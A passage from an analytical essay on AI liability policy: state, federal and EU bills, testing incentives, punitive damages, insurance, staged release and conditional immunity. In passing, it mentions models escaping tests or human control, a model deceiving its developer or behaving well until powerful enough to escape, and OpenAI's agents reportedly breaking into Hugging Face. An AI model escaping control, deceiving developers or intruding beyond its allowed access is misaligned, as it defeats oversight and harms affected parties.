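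New Jersey's A5607 would instead help people who use chatbots. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) reports that the bill would give providers a duty to ensure that their chatbots do not injure users. A provider could be liable even if it took all reasonable care and did not supply the chatbot to the user directly. The bill follows a model law written by EPIC and two other advocacy groups. An Assembly committee approved it 5–1 on 19 October, with one abstention, and in mid-November it was before the Appropriations Committee. It still had to pass both chambers and be signed by the governor.

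A5607 would weaken one advantage of selling through an API, because a developer could no longer defend itself by showing that another company supplied the chatbot. That company would be exposed too, since the bill also covers businesses that distribute chatbots or make them available. The bill applies to customer service and productivity tools, but those rarely injure anyone, so it would matter most for companion apps and for general chatbots that people ask about their health. It would also stop providers from presenting a chatbot's answers as professional advice. A developer could respond by improving its safeguards or, as Ramakrishnan fears, by making its chatbot refuse to discuss medicine.

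The AI consultant Ross Barnes told Giella that once one state classified chatbots as products, others would copy it, and companies would then make a single version that satisfied the toughest law. This is plausible for a design rule, such as a required age check, but less so for a liability rule, because a company pays only for the injuries that the rule covers.

Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent $40 million of injuries across the country. New Jersey has about 3% of America's population, so if only New Jersey made the developer pay for these injuries, the safeguard would save the developer about $1.2 million. Paying the damages, or switching off some answers for users in New Jersey, would be cheaper than adding the safeguard. New Jersey's A5607 would probably change products nationwide only if larger states copied it.

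Another New Jersey bill, A5090, is milder. A company whose generative AI platform did not stop certain kinds of harmful conduct would face a $20,000 civil penalty for each violation, unless it had made reasonable efforts. It was also in committee in November. The two bills differ much as strict liability and negligence do, except that A5090's penalties would not necessarily compensate anyone.

### The Senate's duty of care

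In the US Senate, Republicans John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz have been negotiating a bill on catastrophic AI risks with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters' account of the talks, reports that the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. As of 14 September, the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing about who should test the models.

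The bill's duty of care could increase or reduce developers' liability. If victims could sue a developer for breaching the duty, they might no longer have to prove that it owed them one. If only the government could enforce the duty, and the bill displaced state tort claims along with state AI laws, victims of a catastrophe would have fewer rights than they do now. *Riegel* similarly reduced the rights of patients injured by medical devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review.

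The power to block a release would influence developers more directly than either version of the duty. A company can treat damages as a cost of doing business, but it cannot sell a model that the government has blocked. If the power covered only releases, the company might still use the model internally. This limited power would protect the public from misuse by customers, but not from the model escaping or employees stealing it.

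### The directive that Europe withdrew

The European Commission proposed its AI Liability Directive in September 2022, alongside product liability rules that became law two years later. The product rules do not cover discrimination or breaches of privacy. The AI Liability Directive would have helped people who suffered such harm to prove a claim, while keeping the existing requirement of fault. *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* (Nannini, 2025) describes the directive's two main tools.

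Suppose a company's hiring software rejects a woman and she suspects discrimination. If she had enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court could have ordered the developer of a high-risk system to disclose evidence about it. If the developer refused, the court could have presumed a breach of its duty of care unless the developer proved otherwise. If the developer had broken certain requirements of the EU's AI Act, for example by using poor training data, the court could also have presumed, under some conditions, that this fault caused the software's decision.

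The directive would have given developers of hiring or credit software more reason to comply with the AI Act and keep good records. It would probably have had less effect on which products they built, because a careful developer would still have owed no damages.

In February 2025 the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal, saying it saw no foreseeable agreement. National governments were indeed reluctant. France said the directive might "do more harm than good", several countries had no similar procedure for disclosing evidence, and Czechia noted that nobody had cited court cases showing a need for it. The Commission was also trying to simplify EU law, and the announcement coincided with a summit in Paris where US Vice-President JD Vance attacked further regulation of AI. None of this is evidence that the directive would have stopped companies from building anything.

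Nannini argues that the directive's withdrawal will hurt innovation, because companies must now deal with 27 national sets of rules on evidence and proof. Small European companies would suffer most, since they have fewer lawyers than large American ones. A 2020 study for the European Parliament similarly concluded that differing liability rules lead companies to develop different products for different countries. The argument is reasonable, but the directive would have removed only some of the differences, because it set a minimum and countries could have kept rules more generous to claimants.

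The European Parliament is divided over whether to bring back the proposed directive. In a debate on 22 October 2026, Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules, while Arba Kokalari of the centre-right said that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). But Axel Voss, also of the centre-right, who had been in charge of the directive in Parliament, attacked its withdrawal in 2025, and Jahangir's interview with the policy researcher Risto Uuk names him among the members who have recently spoken about gaps in the law. Parliament cannot introduce a directive itself, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, insisted in October that the AI Act could deal with autonomous agents.

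The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants the new rules to cover the testing and development of AI as well as finished products. That would affect how much freedom a developer gives an unreleased model, a decision that most liability rules barely reach. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman afterwards floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Under the Illinois bill that OpenAI had backed in April, a developer could have escaped liability for such an attack if it was merely careless and the damage reached $1 billion.

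## Whether liability raises or lowers spending on safety

Liability probably makes AI developers spend more on safeguards for the products they sell, but it can also make them reluctant to look for dangers they don't understand, and more reluctant to reveal them. Safety spending covers at least four activities: safeguards on released products, such as filters and age checks; research into unknown risks, such as whether a model might deceive its developer; testing a particular model for problems before release; and disclosing findings to regulators, researchers or the public.

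Most of the evidence concerns safeguards. Medical device makers seem to have launched safer devices after litigation, and AI companies added protections for teenagers after families sued, although regulators were also pressing the AI companies. Safety research differs from safeguards because rivals can use its results. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that AI companies underinvest in safety research partly for this reason and partly because they must pay for it long before it earns anything.

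### What developers are known to spend

Little public data exists on how much AI labs spend on safety. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team researching how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and Jan Leike, who had co-led it, said it had struggled to get computing power. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory classed about 2% of AI research articles from 2017 to 2022 as safety research, but that count excludes unpublished company research.

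Even with better figures, researchers could not isolate the effect of liability. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests also makes the model easier to sell, so a company could record the cost as safety or as product development. Safety budgets tend to grow as companies do. The lawsuits came at the same time as new state laws, bad publicity and more capable models, which affected all the large American developers at once, so researchers have no unaffected group to compare them with.

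### Why a developer might prefer not to know

A company that tests a model creates a record of what it found. Ramakrishnan argues that this record can hurt the company in court by helping victims prove that the model caused their injuries. It can also show that the company knew about the danger, which exposes it to punitive damages, an extra award meant to punish the defendant. Makers of toxic chemicals have long had the same reason to avoid testing.

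But testing also helps a company defend itself, and skipping tests can hurt it in court. In its answer to the Raine suit, OpenAI pointed to its tests of GPT-4o, including tests related to users' mental health. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week so that it could launch before Google.

Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether the developer can fix what it finds. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of containing a fault that would cause $50 million in injuries. A $2 million test would reveal the fault, and a repair would cost $10 million. If the developer doesn't test, victims can prove their case only 40% of the time. If it tests and some injuries still happen, victims who can use the test record win 90% of the time and collect double damages. The developer earns too much from the model to withdraw it.

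| What happens | Developer's expected cost ($ million) |
|---|---|
| The developer does not test | 6 |
| It tests, and the repair prevents every injury | 5 |
| It tests, the repair prevents half the injuries, and victims can use the record | 18.5 |
| The same, but the law keeps the record out of court | 8 |

The developer will test for a fault it can fully repair, but not for one it can only half repair, even though testing for the second would lower the combined cost of tests, repairs and injuries from $15 million to $12.5 million. Poorly understood risks are more likely to have only a partial fix, so Ramakrishnan's argument is more persuasive for research into whether a model might escape human control than for tests of a medical filter.

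The prospect of a lawsuit discourages a developer from looking for faults, but it also encourages the developer to repair a fault once there is a record of it. A developer that has found the half-repairable fault expects to pay $55 million if it makes the repair and $90 million if it ignores the fault.

Strict liability would not solve the problem. Victims would still have to prove causation, and evidence that the company knew of the danger could still lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan adds that evidence of causation would hurt the company even more than under negligence, because the company could no longer avoid liability by showing that it had been careful.

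### Duties to test, penalties and protected reports

Courts already limit how much a company can reduce its liability by staying ignorant of its product's dangers. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to an expert's knowledge of their products and said they had a duty to test them. But a victim of an AI system would have to show what the missing test would have revealed. An expert could do this for a chatbot's answers about suicide by testing the chatbot afterwards, but it would be much harder for a danger that nobody has studied.

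Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could punish wilful ignorance. A developer that lost a lawsuit would owe extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent experts to investigate such risks. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for failing to hire those experts. In the example, the extra damages would have to exceed about $104 million to make testing worthwhile, because an untested model leads to a successful lawsuit only 12% of the time.

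A third approach is to protect companies that report problems. American law bars people from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in suits for damages. A 2005 law similarly protects analyses of medical errors that hospitals send to patient safety organisations, but not the patients' original medical records.

In the example, keeping the test record out of court would reduce the developer's expected cost from $18.5 million to $8 million. Additional damages of about $17 million for failing to test would then be enough. But the protection would also remove the developer's financial reason to repair the fault, since it would expect to pay $20 million either way. A law that protected test records would therefore need to make the developer act on them, or at least send them to a regulator that could make it act.

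Lawsuits also bring out information after people have been hurt, because plaintiffs can demand internal documents. Ramakrishnan cites evidence that private lawsuits helped start some car recalls. Less information comes out when companies settle early, as Character.AI and Google did, and it comes too late for a risk that could first appear as a catastrophe.

### The case for regulation before release

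Makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods face the same temptation not to investigate, but regulators can order them to test their products or report hazards. AI developers have mostly lacked such a regulator, although Illinois will require audits of large developers from 2028. The public also relies unusually heavily on AI companies to learn about the risks, because these companies employ so many of the leading experts. Ramakrishnan finds it "quite disturbing" that tort law could hinder research into those risks.

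He therefore wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and to give officials or independent experts the power to check that they do. In 2024, he had argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. He changed his mind because highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging while knowledge of how to control them is still at an early stage.

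Weil would rely more on liability. He argues that companies have little reason to do more than a rule requires, or to keep improving a product once it is approved. Regulators may also lack the expertise to write good rules. These are sensible objections to replacing liability with regulation, but not to combining them. In the example, a rule could require only the test, which would reveal the fault, and liability would then give the developer a reason to repair it.

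The people who check the tests would have to be independent as well as competent. Ramakrishnan notes that many outside evaluators used to work for the leading AI companies and may still own shares in them. They also depend on those companies for access to the models. If a regulator could demand that access for them, they would have one less reason to be lenient with developers.

### Why damages work better for small, frequent harms

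Suppose a chatbot causes 10,000 injuries a year, each costing $50,000. If the developer is liable for all of them, it owes $500 million a year, and a safeguard that prevents a tenth of the injuries saves it $50 million a year. The developer can also see within a year or two whether the safeguard works.

Now suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $500 billion disaster. The expected harm is again $500 million a year. But a developer with $50 billion in assets is judgment-proof beyond that amount, so a safeguard that cuts the risk by a tenth saves it only $5 million a year in expected liability. The developer also learns very little from experience, because there is a 99% chance that no disaster happens in ten years.

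A disaster could make an AI developer less careful. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that has caused a harm it can't pay for but has not yet lost in court. Since it has little left to lose, it may take another large risk in the hope of earning enough to survive. That could mean rushing out a more powerful model.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil proposes adding punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a much worse one was possible. In the earlier example of a medical adviser, an award of $300 million for each minor accident restored the incentive that bankruptcy had removed.

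American law makes such punitive damages hard to award. According to the standard summary that Ramakrishnan quotes, they are for "outrageous" conduct, such as reckless indifference to other people's rights. Weil wants companies to pay for the remaining risk even if they were not reckless, so courts or legislatures would have to relax the requirement of outrageous conduct.

The Constitution also limits the size of the award. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the victim's compensation would be valid. If the minor accident did $1 million of harm, Weil's award would be 300 times that. He has some support in *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), where the court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams*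 (2007), the court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the case. A legislature might avoid some of these limits by making the company pay a penalty to the state instead.

Even without legal obstacles, a jury would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened. The $300 million figure is based on a 1% chance. If the true chance were 0.01%, the right award would be $3 million. AI experts disagree at least that widely, so the award could depend heavily on which witness the jury believed.

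The proposal also makes the problem of disclosure worse. If a model escapes from a test and the developer catches it before anyone is hurt, nobody can sue, so the company pays nothing as long as it stays silent. If the escape does minor damage, the company has a $300 million incentive to hide the cause. By contrast, American aviation regulators want to learn from near misses, so pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations can usually avoid a penalty. Weil's awards would work best for accidents that outsiders can see and explain for themselves.

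### When insurance makes a company more careful

Liability insurance can weaken the incentive to be careful because the insurer pays for the harm. Suppose a developer could spend $5 million to cut its expected damages from $20 million to $10 million. It would do so if it were uninsured, but not if it had full insurance at a fixed premium. If the insurer inspected the developer's safeguards and charged it $10 million less for being careful, spending the $5 million would be worthwhile again.

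Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, argues that insurance reduces harm when the insurer's efforts outweigh this weakening of incentives. Insurers can inspect a company, refuse to cover it, make it pay part of each claim, or fund safety research. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases premiums partly on what it finds. In one study, drivers who let an insurer monitor them in return for possible discounts became 30% safer.

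Evidence from pollution suggests that insurers do more good when accidents are rare and severe. Trout cites studies in which insurance against routine pollution made companies less careful or helped only slightly, while insurance against disasters such as oil spills reduced harm. An insurer can treat small claims as a normal cost and adjust its premiums later, but one disaster could bankrupt it, so it has more reason to investigate the risk of a disaster beforehand.

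Insurers can also reduce claims without reducing injuries. Trout cites research reporting that insurers coached employers to avoid discrimination suits without making workplaces fairer, and that cyber insurers hired lawyers who hid damaging findings. An AI insurer could likewise advise a developer not to write down what it learned about a model. Trout thinks clear, strict liability makes this less tempting, because the developer has less to gain from hiding evidence of carelessness.

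He also warns that, under negligence, a single insurer for the whole industry might oppose better safety practices. If one developer proved that a new safeguard worked, courts might expect the others to adopt it, and the insurer would have to pay claims against those that did not. The insurer would help the worst companies meet the existing standard but have less interest in raising it.

### What insurers now cover

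When Trout wrote in late 2025, ordinary business insurance policies probably covered most of the smaller AI harms seen by then, such as mistaken advice. They generally excluded war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, so few covered the catastrophes that worry AI experts most.

In 2026 insurers also began to exclude more of the ordinary risks. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are spreading through general liability policies (which cover injuries and property damage) and professional liability policies (which cover mistakes in a company's work). Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that 2,369 generative AI exclusions are in force and that no product from the regular state-regulated market replaces the lost cover. That number is hard to interpret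 without knowing how many policies have no such exclusion.

Many insurance policies do not mention AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a divided market in which this omission could lead to disputed claims. Trout notes that American courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favour. This gives insurers a reason to write explicit exclusions.

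Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risks to insurers, says insurers are removing AI coverage from policies faster than they are adding it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). Hinton also reports that standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. If that figure is roughly right, insurers can't simply reuse their cybersecurity checklists to decide which AI companies are careful.

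These reports mostly concern businesses that use AI, not the companies that develop models, but the exclusions could still affect developers. A clinic whose insurer won't cover an AI adviser may refuse to buy it, or require the developer to promise to cover the clinic's losses. If the developer agrees, it has more reason to make the adviser accurate.

Trout would require each of the few leading developers to buy at least $2 billion of catastrophic cover from a financially strong insurer, which could not be a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. If that cost 10% of the amount covered, a rate within the range he considers plausible, each developer would pay $200 million a year. Because he doubts that insurers will offer much of this cover voluntarily, he suggests that developers form a jointly owned insurer, with the government ready to make existing insurers provide the cover if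 developers fail to form one.

Such an insurer would have a strong reason to study catastrophic risks. But $2 billion is 0.4% of the $500 billion disaster in the example above, so the premium would reflect only a small part of the harm. Trout responds that precautions against moderate disasters should also reduce the chance of larger ones. That seems likely for theft of a model's weights, for instance, but less certain for a model that behaves well until it becomes powerful enough to escape control.

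### Testing through limited release

Even a company that can pay for all the harm it causes will take too much risk if it underestimates the danger. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer that is more optimistic than the rest of society. The developer can sell an AI product to everyone immediately or start with a small group of users, whose experience may show whether the product is dangerous.

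Suppose a product would earn $100 million a year and is either harmless or does $300 million of damage a year to outsiders. Society thinks there is a 50% chance that it is dangerous, while the developer thinks the chance is 20%. If the developer must pay for all the damage, it expects to pay $60 million a year, which is less than the product would earn, so it launches to everyone. By society's estimate, the expected damage is $150 million, so the first year costs society $50 million on average. By the second year everyone knows whether the product is dangerous, and it stays on sale only if it is harmless. That year is worth $50 million to society on average, so the expected gain over the two years is zero.

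If a regulator had limited the first year to 1% of users, and that had been enough to reveal the truth, the first year would have cost $0.5 million and society would have gained $49.5 million over the two years.

In the model, the probability of learning something useful is (m/k)^α, where m is the number of early users, k is the number that guarantees useful information, and α is between 0 and 1. If k is one million and α is ½, a trial with 10,000 users has a 10% chance of producing useful information, and one with 250,000 has a 50% chance. Each extra user raises that chance by less than the one before but adds the same expected harm, so the best trial is often much smaller than a full release.

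The regulator could instead charge the developer for the expected harm in advance. An optimistic developer would then test on too many people, because it expects good results. To correct the charge, the regulator would need to know how optimistic the developer was, and developers would exaggerate their worries to pay less. Guerreiro and colleagues find that requiring a trial before deciding on wider release avoids this problem, even when a company's payments cannot exceed its revenue.

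Their result qualifies one of Weil's main arguments, that liability works even when people disagree about AI's risks. Legislators don't have to agree on the risks to impose liability, but each developer then acts on its own estimate of them. Trout suspects that the developer in the greatest hurry will often be the one that most underestimates the danger. Compulsory insurance could help, because the premium would depend on the insurer's estimate rather than the developer's.

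Limited release would not prevent every harm. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that harm grows with the number of users, but a single user might be enough to make a pathogen, and a model could escape before it had any customers. A developer also cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights, so in their analysis the regulator can only allow or forbid such a release. They also judge the outcome by society's beliefs, so an overly pessimistic regulator could keep a good product off the market.

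They see Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026 as an example of such a trial. The release does show that a developer may limit access without being ordered to. But Anthropic's stated purpose was to help organisations secure their software, not to test the model on a small group to decide whether everyone should have it.

### Which conditions should earn immunity

Conditional immunity replaces the threat of damages with a list of requirements, so it removes a company's legal reason to take any safety measure that isn't on the list. Suppose two safeguards cost $5 million each, one preventing $20 million of harm and the other $15 million. A developer that pays for all the harm buys both. If the law grants immunity in return for the first safeguard, the developer has no legal reason to buy the second.

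*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) examines two such bills. California's SB 813 would have the state's attorney general license private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would get a defence against claims for injury and property damage. The federal RISE Act would protect developers from claims over errors their products make when licensed professionals, such as doctors, use them. The professionals would bear the liability instead. To qualify, developers would have to publish documents about their products' training data, limits and known failures.

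Haykel worries that SB 813's certifiers would compete for customers by being lenient. An audit could also become outdated within weeks as models change, and the attorney general may not know enough to recognise a bad certifier. Because certification is voluntary, reckless companies could opt out, although they would then remain liable.

The RISE Act's documents could help doctors choose safer products. In the model by De Chiara and colleagues, making doctors liable works well if they can see how much the developer has invested in accuracy. But published error rates from independent tests would be more useful to doctors than a long list of possible failures, which doesn't show how often they happen.

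The table shows how a company could satisfy various conditions without becoming much safer.

| Condition | How a developer could meet it on paper | What would make it more effective |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Write vague promises | Specific limits, and loss of immunity for breaking them |
| Publish product documents | List every possible failure | Error rates from independent tests |
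| Pass an outside audit | Choose a lenient auditor | A regulator chooses the auditor and requires a new audit after major changes |
| Report incidents | Define "incident" narrowly | A legal definition, and loss of immunity for hiding one |
| Carry insurance | Buy it from a subsidiary | An independent insurer that covers catastrophes |
| Begin with a limited release | Pick users unlikely to find problems | A regulator approves the trial group and decides on wider release |

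Removing immunity from companies that hide incidents would partly counter the incentive that Ramakrishnan describes. A company would keep its protection if it disclosed a problem but risk both ordinary and punitive damages if it concealed one. This works only if people can discover the concealment, so audits and protections for whistleblowers would strengthen the condition.

Immunity weakens deterrence least when a disaster is so large that the developer could not have paid for the damage anyway. Illinois's SB 3444 was aimed at disasters, but its immunity began at $1 billion in property damage, which the largest developers could pay. The bill also required no outside audit. A narrower immunity could cover only damages beyond what the developer and its insurer could pay. Victims would lose little because they could not have collected that money. But the immunity would also be worth little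 to the developer, which would have no reason to accept costly conditions in return.
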